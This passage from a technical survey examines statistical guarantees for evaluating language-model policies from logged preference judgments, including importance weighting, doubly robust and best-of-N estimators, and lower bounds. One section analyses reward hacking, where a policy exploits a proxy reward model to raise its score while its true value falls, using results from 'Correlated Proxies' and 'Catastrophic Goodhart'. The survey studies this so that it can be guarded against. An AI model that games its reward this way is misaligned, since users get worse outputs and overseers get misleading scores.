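The theorem covers one target policy, fixed in advance. It also requires every comparison to include an option known to have zero reward. Li and colleagues liken choosing this option to a rater making an error, but a rater who clicks "can't decide" isn't choosing something worth exactly zero. Ordinary pairwise comparisons have no such option, so developers would have to build one into the labeling.

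Another assumption is Bellman completeness. For every value function that the network could represent at one step, the expected value one step earlier, under the target policy, must be smooth. An evaluator can't test this for every possible network, or look up the smoothness and dimension that determine how large the networks should be. With a million transitions and smoothness 2, the recommended width, up to a constant factor, is about 19,000 if the dimension is 10 and 2,200 if it is 5. The evaluator therefore still has to choose the network size by rule of thumb.

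Even if all these quantities were known, the bound would be loose. Each term of $\kappa_1$ is at least 1, so the factor $H\kappa_1$ is at least $H^2$. In a ten-step task, the policy value lies between 0 and 10, and the leading term is at least $100\,K^{-1/7}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing that to 10, the largest possible error, takes ten million transitions per step.

Without the missing constants, the evaluator also can't turn the bound into a confidence interval. If the average error were known to be at most 0.01, Markov's inequality would give a 95% interval of ±0.2, but the theorem gives no such number. An and Zhang similarly complain that many reward-learning bounds depend on the complexity of the reward class or on the optimal parameters, so nobody can compute them when these are unknown.

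### Intervals from importance weights

With a single step and known response probabilities, an evaluator can compute an interval without a reward model. The importance-weighted estimate is an average of independent terms $w_iz_i$. If judgments lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds $w_{\max}$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the 95% interval

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}}(\pi)\pm w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

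This interval is valid for a log of any size. In the three-response example, the largest weight is 7, so 1,000 records give an interval of ±0.30. An estimate of 0.38 would then be compatible with values from 0.08 to 0.68. That range includes 0.50, the logging policy's value, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the target policy is better or worse than the logging policy.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide interval because it uses only the range of the terms. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses their sample variance and gives a narrower interval when large terms are rare. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors is narrower still, but it relies on a normal approximation that can fail in small logs.

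| 95% interval in the three-response example | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | ±0.30 | ±0.095 |
| Empirical Bernstein | ±0.18 | ±0.043 |
| Normal approximation | ±0.075 | ±0.024 |

The first two require the largest possible weight, which may exceed the largest weight in the log. For example, a ten-record log without the third response has no weight above 1. With a language model, if the target policy can be 10% more likely than the logging policy to produce each of 500 tokens, the weight of the whole response can reach $1.1^{500}$, about $5\times10^{20}$.

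Clipping the weights partly solves this problem. When judgments can't be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate's average, so a lower confidence bound for the clipped average is also one for the policy value. With 1,000 records and weights clipped at 2, a typical one-sided 95% Hoeffding bound in the example is 0.15, compared with 0.11 without clipping. The evaluator has to choose the clipping limit without looking at the judgments used to compute the bound.

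When deciding whether to replace a policy, one wants a lower bound on the new policy's value. Thomas and colleagues developed such bounds in 2015 to guard against doing worse than a baseline, as Schweisthal and colleagues note. For long responses, however, the bounds may be too low to support any replacement. If raters had preferred every response in the earlier log of 10,000 judgments of 500-token responses to its competitor, the target policy's value would be 1, but the typical lower bound would be only about 0.5, even with the best clipping limit, around 12. With 10,000 new judgments of the target policy, all of them wins, the lower bound would be 0.99.

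### Double robustness for preferences

A reward or preference model can reduce the noise in the weighted estimate. For pairwise comparisons, Xu and colleagues give a formula for how much error remains. Their June 2025 estimator, introduced earlier, targets the probability that a person prefers the target policy's response to the logging policy's. Let $e_g$ be the root-mean-square error of the preference model and $e_\mu$ the root-mean-square proportional error in the estimated logging probabilities. With $n$ comparisons, the estimator's mean squared error is

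$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eff}}}{n}+O\Big(\frac{e_g}{n}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{e_\mu}{n}\Big)+O\big(e_g^2\,e_\mu^2\big).$$

The first term is the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest mean squared error achievable in large samples without assuming a particular form for people's preferences. The next two terms are extra variance, which shrinks faster than the first term as the data grow. The last term is squared bias, which doesn't shrink with $n$ unless the models improve.

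The bias becomes negligible only if the product $e_ge_\mu$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 comparisons, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so errors of 0.1 in both models would be too large, whereas errors of 0.1 and 0.02 might be acceptable. If the developers know the logging probabilities exactly, the bias is zero. The estimate is then an average of independent terms, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors is valid if the log is large enough.

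An efficient estimator can still be noisy. In the three-response example with 1,000 records, the corresponding bound is a standard error of 0.033, which the doubly robust estimator attains with a perfect reward model. This is more than twice the standard error of fresh judgments.

Xu and colleagues also require the importance weights to be at most some constant. Most pairs of language models technically meet this condition, since they give every token some probability and stop after a finite length. But the constant can be as large as the $5\times10^{20}$ above, and then the theorem guarantees little for any realistic dataset. The models must also be fitted to data other than the comparisons used in the evaluation. Evaluators can ensure this by splitting the dataset into parts and using each part only with models fitted to the others.

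The same product of errors appears in the bound on how far a policy trained with the estimator falls short of the best one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this bound contains the reward error multiplied by the error in the logging probabilities, while the bound for a PPO-trained policy contains the reward error without that multiplier. If the reward error is 0.2 and the logging error is 0.1, these terms are 0.02 for the estimator and 0.2 for PPO, apart from constants and other terms. Both bounds are upper limits, so the smaller one doesn't prove that the policy is better.

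### Less noise in the reward model

The same kind of correction can make the reward model less noisy. In April 2025, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, proposed variance-reduced preference optimization. They first fit a flexible preference model, which may drop the Bradley-Terry assumption, and then use it to help fit a simpler reward model. The simpler model minimizes

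$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\hat\ell_i(\theta)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{new pairs}}\big[\hat\ell(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the simpler model's parameters, and $\ell_i$ is its usual loss on the recorded choice. $\hat\ell_i$ is the loss the flexible model predicts for the same pair, averaged over the two possible choices. The last term averages this predicted loss over new pairs of responses from the logging policy. If that policy is known, the two predicted losses cancel on average, even when the flexible model is wrong.

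The gain arises because, as described earlier, the best fit of an overly simple reward model depends on the responses in its training data. Averaging over many generated pairs removes some of this dependence. If the simple model is correct, its best fit is the same for every sample of responses, and there is no gain.

Ye and colleagues prove that the variance of the fitted parameters falls by an amount proportional to $1/n$, apart from two remainder terms. The first depends on the flexible model's largest error on any pair and also shrinks as $1/n$, so the proof guarantees a gain only if that error is small. The second is of order $p^{3/2}/n^{3/2}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. If the constants are of ordinary size, this term is negligible compared with the $1/n$ reduction only when $n$ is much larger than $p^3$. For a reward model with 100 features, that means well over a million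 comparisons.

For off-policy evaluation, bias is the more important limitation. Lower variance only brings the estimate closer to the simple model that best fits the logging policy's responses, and that model may still misjudge those of the target policy. Ye and colleagues report that evaluators preferred 77–81% of their trained policy's responses to those of baseline methods on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. This result supports the method for training policies, but it doesn't test an estimate of policy value.

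### Ranking models that people have already compared

Public leaderboards pose an easier version of the problem, because people have already judged responses from every model on the list. But the pairs chosen for labeling may be unrepresentative. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, correct for this by weighting each label by one over the probability that someone would label that pair of models on that prompt. These weights don't involve the probability of the text, so they don't grow with its length.

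Suppose that an automatic judge predicts that model A beats model B 70% of the time. People label a random 10% of 1,000 prompts and prefer A in 55 of the 100 comparisons. Each label gets a weight of 10, and the corrected win rate is

$$0.70+\frac{10}{1{,}000}\,(55-70)=0.55,$$

with a standard error of about 0.05. The uncorrected estimate would be 0.70 with no apparent uncertainty, because the judge makes the same prediction every time.

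Frauen and colleagues extend this to any score that is a differentiable function of the preference probabilities, averaged over prompts. Examples include the Borda score, which is a model's average probability of beating the other models, and a version of the Bradley-Terry score that remains well defined when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The correction multiplies each prediction error by its weight and by the derivative of the score, so an error contributes more when it has a larger effect on the ranking.

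Their theorem states that the corrected scores are approximately normal in large samples and as precise as possible without further assumptions. They use this result to compute intervals that should contain all the true scores simultaneously 95% of the time. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the intervals for Borda scores did so in 94% of runs, compared with 17% without the correction. The corrected intervals for Bradley-Terry scores did so in 85% to 90% of runs across the three sample sizes tested.

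These intervals require every pair of models to have some chance of being labeled on every kind of prompt. That chance may depend on the prompt but not on the person's judgment of the answers. Website visitors who vote mainly when one answer is terrible would violate the second condition, and the correction can't remove the resulting bias. An organizer can satisfy both conditions by assigning pairs at random and getting a label every time.

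Organizers can also choose which labels to buy. Frauen and colleagues derive the rule that minimizes the total variance of the scores for a given budget, which is to collect more labels where people disagree, where the score is sensitive to the answer, and where labels are cheap. In simulations, this reduced the mean squared error for Borda scores by only about 8% compared with random selection, and the margin of error on each figure was more than 20%.

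They also applied the method to 32,980 prompts and 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The uncorrected intervals had almost no width, and the ranking from Bradley-Terry scores was further from the published one than the rankings from the other scores. An evaluator still has to decide which score to report. The method also can't rank a new checkpoint until people have compared some of its responses.

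### Best-of-N without response probabilities

Evaluating a new policy from old judgments normally requires the probability of each response, which many commercial models don't reveal. In October 2026, Schweisthal and colleagues showed that best-of-N is an exception, because its importance weights depend only on how a response's score ranks among other responses from the same model.

For a given prompt, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Response $y$ wins if all N draws score no higher than $y$, but not all of them score lower. The probability of this is $F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$. If no two different responses have the same score, a single draw produces $y$ with probability $F(y)-F^-(y)$. The importance weight is therefore

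$$w_N(y)=\frac{F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N}{F(y)-F^-(y)}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}F(y)^{N-1-\ell}\,F^-(y)^{\ell}.$$

The last expression no longer contains the probability of the response. In the three-response example, selecting by the reward model's scores gives the following weights and values.

| N | Weights of the three responses | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70, 1.60, 1.90 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
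| 8 | 0.08, 1.86, 5.70 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

For long texts, any one response is so unlikely that $F$ and $F^-$ are almost equal, and the weight is close to $N F(y)^{N-1}$. When $N$ is 8, the top response gets a weight of about 8 and the median response about 0.06. No weight exceeds $N$, however long the responses are. The average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, so 1,000 judgments have an effective sample size of about 234 when $N$ is 8, but only about 8 when $N$ is 256.

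The evaluator estimates the ranks by drawing a pool of $M$ extra responses to each prompt and scoring them automatically. Simply raising the estimated rank to the power $N-1$ would cause bias. Schweisthal and colleagues instead average over every possible set of $N-1$ competitors from the pool. If $L$ responses in the pool score below the logged response and none is identical to it, the estimated weight is

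$$\hat w_N=N\binom{L}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{N-1}.$$

With N = 3 and a pool of ten responses, eight of which have lower scores, this weight is 3 × 28/45 = 1.87, compared with 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 for the biased version. The same pool can be used for every N up to $M+1$. It also gives the direct estimate, which is the average of a reward model's predictions for the winners of all sets of N responses. Adding the reward model's weighted errors on the logged judgments gives a doubly robust estimator that needs only one human judgment per prompt.

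The resulting interval theorem holds for a fixed N and any pool of at least $N-1$ responses. As the number of prompts $n$ grows, the estimate becomes normally distributed around the true value, so

$$\hat V\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$$

is a valid 95% interval in large samples, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt estimates. The reward model doesn't have to be correct. If it does become accurate and the pool also grows, the interval becomes as narrow as one based on the exact weights.

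The evaluator can control whether some of the assumptions hold. The score and reward models must be trained on data other than the evaluation log, and the extra responses must come from the same model as the logged ones. An unannounced update to a commercial model would violate the second requirement. Judges that give whole-number scores from 1 to 10 would produce many ties, which violates the assumption that there are none. A fixed rule for ordering tied responses would solve this if the deployed system used it too.

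Schweisthal and colleagues also give a rule for choosing N from a fixed list. For each N above 1, they compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw. They choose the N with the highest bound, or keep N = 1 if no bound is positive. The bounds have to hold for all candidates simultaneously, because checking more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one looks good by chance.

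The method multiplies each prompt's deviation from the average by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, then records the largest standardized total across the candidates. It repeats this many times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values to set the bounds. If the estimates for eight candidates were independent, this percentile would be about 2.49, compared with 1.645 for the usual one-sided test. An estimated improvement of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 would then pass the usual test but fail this one. In practice the percentile is usually lower, because estimates for different N share the same data.

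For the rule to choose an N that is worse than a single draw, that N must have a positive lower bound even though its true improvement is negative. At least one bound must then be wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time in the limit. This is the no-harm theorem:

$$P\big(V(\text{chosen }N)\ge V(N=1)\big)\ge0.95-o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ is a quantity that goes to zero as the log grows. A second part of the theorem states that the chosen policy's value approaches the best on the list. Neither part specifies how large a log has to be.

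### The guarantees compared

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can a user check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation with learned rewards (Li and colleagues) | Average error shrinks at a stated rate, with unknown constants | Zero-reward option, smooth rewards and future values, Bellman completeness, suitable network sizes | Mostly no |
| Importance weighting with a Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein interval | Valid 95% interval for a log of any size | Exact response probabilities, known largest weight, independent records | Often for short lists of actions, rarely for long texts |
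| Doubly robust win rate (Xu and colleagues) | Error vanishes with more data if either model is correct | Bounded weights, models fitted on separate data | Logging probabilities if developers have the logging model, the preference model only in part |
| Variance-reduced preference optimization (Ye and colleagues) | Less variance in a misspecified reward model's parameters in large samples | Known logging policy, accurate flexible preference model, few parameters for the amount of data | Partly |
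| Debiased model ranking (Frauen and colleagues) | Valid intervals for the scores of compared models in large samples | Every pair can get a label, and labeling doesn't depend on the judgment | Yes if organizers assign pairs at random and people always answer |
| Best-of-N estimator (Schweisthal and colleagues) | Valid interval for each N in large samples | Same model for logged and extra responses, no tied scores, separate data for the score and reward models | Mostly yes, though a provider may change its model |
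| Best-of-N selection rule (Schweisthal and colleagues) | At most a 5% chance of choosing worse than a single draw in large samples | The same, plus a fixed list of N | Mostly yes, but not whether the log is large enough |

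## What cannot be guaranteed, and why

All the guarantees above depend on assumptions about the log, the policy or people's preferences. A better method could drop some of these assumptions. Researchers have proved that others are unavoidable, using lower bounds, which are theorems about the smallest error that any estimator can achieve.

### Responses missing from the log

If the target policy gives a response that never appears in the log, we can't determine the value of that response from the log alone. Suppose the logging policy in the three-response example never gave the third response. The target policy's value is 0.87 if raters always prefer that response to the competitor's, and 0.17 if they never do. The log looks the same in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.35 in one of them.

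Rare responses cause almost the same problem. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart only if the response appears in the log at least once. If the logging policy gives the response one time in a million, 99% of logs with 10,000 records don't contain it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to explain why data coverage determines how much data an evaluator needs.

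Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, worked out a limit for logs that may contain every response, but some of them rarely. They fix the two policies and allow any reward whose average for each response lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and whose noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$. If prompts practically never repeat and the log is large enough, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least

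$$\frac{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2\sigma^2]+\mathbb E_\mu[w^2R_{\max}^2]}{700\,n}$$

for some reward in this class, where $w$ is the importance weight.

The second term is surprising because it remains even when raters are perfectly consistent. To derive it, the proof draws a reward of either 0 or $R_{\max}$ at random for each prompt-response pair, then keeps that reward fixed. Each pair appears at most once in the data, so the evaluator cannot distinguish these fixed differences from noise, and data on one prompt do not help it estimate rewards for another.

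With the weights of the three-response example, 1,000 different prompts, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma^2=1/4$, the bound is a root-mean-square error of about 0.003. Importance weighting had a standard error of 0.038, so the constant 700 makes the bound very loose. The form of the bound is still useful, because importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator have worst-case errors of the same form, so no estimator can improve on them by more than a constant factor across the whole class. For long responses, the condition on the size of the log is a serious restriction. The earlier lognormal calculation with 500 tokens would require tens of trillions of records to meet it.

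If people's judgments follow patterns across prompts, a reward model may converge to the true reward, and the term with $R_{\max}$ then disappears in large samples. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) set up the same worst-case analysis for a single repeated situation, where averaging the judgments of each action gives such a model. But Wang, Agarwal and Dudík warn that convergence is hard in practice, because simple models stay biased and flexible ones need too much data when prompts have many features. The term with $\sigma^2$ remains even with a perfect reward model.

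SWITCH is a compromise that uses importance weights up to some threshold and the reward model for responses with larger weights. The rule for choosing the threshold assumes that the reward model is as wrong as possible wherever it is used. In the three-response example, using the model for the third response could cause an error of up to 0.7, so with 1,000 records the rule keeps the weights, which avoids a bias of 0.42. It would make the same choice even if the reward model were perfect.

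### Why a high effective sample size is not enough

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give a limit that is easier to calculate. Take any set of responses that the target policy produces with probability $\alpha$ and the logging policy with probability $\beta$. If the judgments of each response in the set have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, the standard error of importance weighting is at least

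$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the weights vary within the set, and is zero if they are all equal. The proof takes two steps. The variance of a weighted judgment is at least the raters' noise times the average squared weight, and the set alone contributes at least $\alpha^2/\beta$ to that average.

For the third response in the example, $\alpha$ is 0.7, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.46. With 1,000 records, the standard error must be at least 0.032, close to the actual 0.038. If the logging policy gave the response only 0.1% of the time, the minimum would be 0.32, which is too large for a useful estimate of a win rate.

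Making the weights more even raises the effective sample size but doesn't change which responses are in the log. In the example, about 100 of the 1,000 records contain the third response, whatever the weights. Clipping the weights at 2 raises the effective sample size from 20% to 41% of the log. Setting every weight to 1 raises it to 100%, but the estimate is then 0.50, the logging policy's value. A small log that happens to contain only the first response also has an effective sample size of 100%.

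Landesberg and Narayan state their bound for any estimator of this type, but their proof uses the exact weights. Clipping the weights at 2 introduces a bias of 0.15 but gives a standard error of 0.014, well below the claimed minimum. Altering the weights can therefore bring the standard error below the bound, though it can't supply the missing information.

In practice, they define the set as the responses most typical of the target model, with $\alpha=0.9$, and advise against relying on logs when $\beta$ is below 0.7. In their experiment, $\beta$ was between 0.19 and 0.49 for policies that differed meaningfully. At those values, $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is only 1.3 to 2.1, so any larger loss of precision must come from uneven weights within the set.

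Longer responses make $\beta$ smaller. If two models differ by a constant amount per token, the logging model's chance of producing a response typical of the target model falls exponentially with the number of tokens. In a simulation with moderate to large per-token differences, this chance fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400.

For language models, the remedy is to generate new responses from the target policy and have people label some of them. Landesberg and Narayan recommend doing this for each policy to test whether an automatic judge's average error is zero. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.05, and the test would usually miss an average error of that size. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 labels.

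### Errors that grow with the number of steps

When a policy acts many times, even data that look ideal may not be enough to estimate its value. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider tasks in which every policy's expected future reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the logged data cover all the features equally well. Under these conditions, ordinary regression works for a single step, but they prove that for $H$ steps any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records in the worst case to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

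The worst case has $d/2$ ordinary states at each step and one special state, where the target policy starts and remains. The log contains only the ordinary states. The features of the special state make its value $\sqrt{d/2}$ times that of an ordinary one, so the evaluator can in principle calculate it from the logged data. But any error in the estimate is multiplied by the same factor at each step back from the end.

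With 20 features and ten steps, errors grow by a factor of 100,000. If the average final reward in the log is 0, the policy's value is 0, but if that average is 0.00001, the value is 1. Because individual rewards are +1 or −1, it takes around ten billion records to tell these averages apart.

The number of records needed does not grow exponentially with the number of steps if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the data is close enough to the target policy's behavior for the mismatch factors to stay small. These factors multiply across steps, so a factor of 2 at each of ten steps already gives 1,024. The second is Bellman completeness, which Li and colleagues assume.

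*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) showed that good data coverage is not sufficient for reliable evaluation, even if the evaluator's class of functions contains the true value function. Its counterexamples used rather unnatural logs, such as ones that record only the first two steps. Jia and colleagues showed that the problem persists when logs contain complete sequences from a single logging policy. In their worst case, the number of sequences needed grows exponentially with the number of steps per sequence, $H$. This holds even though the target policy takes each action in each situation at most about $H^3$ times as often as the logging policy does, and the evaluator knows that the true value function is one of two candidates.

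There are so many situations that hardly any appears twice in the log, so the evaluator has to pool situations that both candidate functions treat alike, even though those situations may lead to different futures. In one example, the target policy leaves a certain group of situations within two steps, but in the pooled data it appears to stay with a probability of at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ per step, or 75% in a ten-step task ($H = 10$). The amount of data about that group also roughly halves with each step.

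*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents such worst-case results as the reason for assuming Bellman completeness. Many real tasks may be easier, but the theorems provide no way to tell which ones are. The problem does not arise when a language model answers a single prompt, because that is a one-step task.

### Choosing a policy with the data that evaluate it

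The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a 95% interval may not be valid for a policy chosen with the same data. If 50 equally good checkpoints have estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be about 2.25 standard errors too high on average. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of that estimate contains the true value only 28% of the time.

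Neighboring checkpoints from one training run share many of their estimation errors, so picking the checkpoint with the highest estimate overstates its value by less than if the errors were independent. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.9, the chosen checkpoint's estimate is only about 0.7 standard errors too high on average.

Training against a reward model is a much larger search of the same kind. If a policy learns to give the highest-scoring of 50 equally good responses to each prompt, and the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, its average score will be about 0.22 too high. Testing the policy on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the policy repeats the search on each one.

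The best-of-N selection rule accounts for choosing among candidates by using bounds that hold for all of them simultaneously. A simpler method, for 50 checkpoints, is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which widens each interval from ±1.96 to ±3.29 standard errors. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) computes lower confidence bounds for choosing among candidate policies. The chosen policy's bound needs the same adjustment to be valid after selection.

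A Hoeffding interval widens slowly as the number of candidate policies grows, and going from one policy to a million makes it only 2.2 times as wide. But training chooses from far more than a million. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. A Hoeffding interval of ±0.05 that covered all of them would require about two trillion judgments, even if reweighting added no noise. This count of settings is crude, because many of them give nearly the same policy, but a more careful count would have to be enormously smaller to be useful.

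Collecting new human labels after training, with the policy frozen, is much cheaper and makes the ordinary confidence interval for a single policy valid again.

### A small average error can hide a large loss

A reward model may predict judgments well on average and still lead training to a bad policy. Suppose the logging policy in the three-response example gives the responses 79.9%, 20% and 0.1% of the time. The reward model's average error on the log is only 0.0006, and its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the true win rates. A policy trained purely to maximize the score always gives the third response. That policy's score is 0.90, but its true value is 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the logging policy.

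Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in this way. The proxy reward is correlated with the true reward under some base policy, but a policy that optimizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. They also prove that the gain in proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, limits the damage. For a single step, with the logging policy as the base, one can write such a bound as

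$$V(\pi)-V(\mu)\;\ge\;\frac{s}{\rho\,\hat s}\Big[\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\mu)-\hat s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)}\Big].$$

Here $\hat V$ is the average score, $\rho$ is the correlation between the true reward and the score, and $s$ and $\hat s$ are their respective standard deviations, all under the logging policy. $\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)$ is the average squared importance weight minus 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result and gives the same penalty strength, $\hat s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

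The score is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The penalty comes from the remainder, which has a standard deviation of $\hat s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most that standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

| New policy | Gain in score | Penalty | Guaranteed change in value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
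| Always the second response | 0.080 | 0.037 | at least 0.046 | 0.080 |
| Always the third response | 0.380 | 0.591 | at least −0.229 | −0.220 |

The inequality holds for every policy, including one selected by its score during training. But the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from noisy labels, and the penalty is large for long responses. In the 500-token calculation, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 12. With a correlation of 0.89, the average score would have to rise by 5.4 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

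Developers usually penalize the KL divergence instead. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this may give no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are not exponentially rare. Suppose a response from the starting model scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for large $t$. A new policy gives responses scoring above 10,000 in 0.1% of cases and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's value changes by at most 0.001.

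Making the extreme responses rarer and their scores higher can raise the average score without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 10, and the penalty would discourage it. The $\chi^2$ divergence also reveals the problem, because it is about a million in the heavy-tailed case.

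Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive theorem. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can make the optimal policy's true reward arbitrarily large. They checked two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, which makes the extreme case less likely for those models, but they think real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward. The negative theorem proves that such bad policies exist, not that training would find them. Capping the scores rules out the heavy-tailed case, but the loss can still be large, as in the three-response example, where scores never exceed 1.

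### When the preference model is wrong

An estimate can also be precise but measure the wrong quantity. Suppose that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, and that 60% of raters prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, while the other 40% do so with probability 0.01. Overall, they choose A 54.4% of the time, so a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their choices gives A a reward advantage of 0.18. Averaging the raters' own reward differences instead gives B an advantage of 0.52, because the minority's preference is much stronger.

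A population in which everyone prefers A 54.4% of the time would produce the same anonymous comparisons. Developers could distinguish the two populations by recording who made each choice and asking the same people repeatedly. They would still have to decide whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one, which they cannot settle by collecting more data.

Preferences that form a cycle cause a different error. In the earlier cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next. If the log contains no comparisons between the first and third responses, a Bradley-Terry model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that the first beats the third 80% of the time, when it actually wins a third of the time. Testing the model on held-out comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal the error, but labeling the missing pair would.

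Xu and colleagues avoid both kinds of misfit by estimating a win rate without the Bradley-Terry model, but the result applies only to the named opponent. A more ambitious aim is to find a policy that no opponent beats on average. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for general preferences, good coverage of one such policy isn't enough to guarantee finding it, because a policy's quality then depends on its results against opponents whose responses the data may not contain.

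### Guarantees for training methods

Some training methods have guarantees despite these obstacles. Huang and colleagues prove one for chi-squared preference optimization when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log z$ as a response's reward, where $z$ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The new method uses $\beta(z+\log z)$ instead, which discourages the policy from making any response vastly more likely than it was under the starting model.

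Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi^*$ any policy one wants to compare it with. With high probability and a suitable $\beta$,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$C(\pi^*)$ is the average squared importance weight for the comparison policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. True rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward differences that the trained policies imply.

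The data have to cover the comparison policy well, but not every policy that training might choose, if the method uses a principle called pessimism. A pessimistic method scores each policy by a lower bound on its value and chooses the policy with the highest bound. The chosen policy is worth at least its own lower bound, which is no smaller than the comparison policy's. It therefore falls short of the comparison policy by at most the gap between the comparison policy's value and the comparison policy's lower bound. Policies that look good only because of errors on poorly covered responses get low bounds, so the method doesn't choose them.

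DPO lacks this protection. In an example that Huang and colleagues constructed, its shortfall shrinks only as $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The new method's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million therefore halves DPO's shortfall and reduces the new method's by a factor of about 32.

The guarantee limits how far the learned policy's value can fall below the comparison policy's, but it doesn't estimate either value. If the shortfall is at most 0.05, the learned policy could be slightly worse than the comparison policy or far better. The guarantee still holds if both policies are bad. It also covers only policies trained by this method, so an evaluator can't apply it to a policy trained another way.

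The required sample size is also discouraging. Suppose that $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are both log 9, so that no preference is stronger than 90%. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 against the starting model takes about 3.2 million times $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ comparisons. For a billion-parameter model, that logarithm is about 11 billion in the crude count.

Choosing $\beta$ brings back the original problem, because the best value depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. When the policies come from a class of reward models, one choice of $\beta$ works for all comparison policies at once, but it depends on the candidates' true values, and Huang and colleagues say that it is unclear how to choose it from data. A safe default exists, but its bound grows in proportion to $C(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root.

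## Tests in which the true value can be computed

Researchers can measure an estimator's error directly on a problem where they know the true reward or can run the target policy many times. They estimate the policy's value from logs alone, compare the estimate with the true value, and repeat with fresh logs. Such problems are much simpler than evaluating a deployed chatbot.

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 ran tests in which the true value can be computed, using language models or simplified versions of them. Only one involves comparisons between responses. The others use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

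### Choosing among seven responses

Bhargava and colleagues simulated prompts with seven possible responses each. They computed each response's true reward using a formula with 16 features, and a simulated person ranked the responses based on these rewards. The logging policy was a noisy copy of this formula, so it usually favored good responses, and each target policy was a noisy copy of the logging policy. In each of 50 runs, the researchers used 3,000 logged lists to estimate the values of five target policies.

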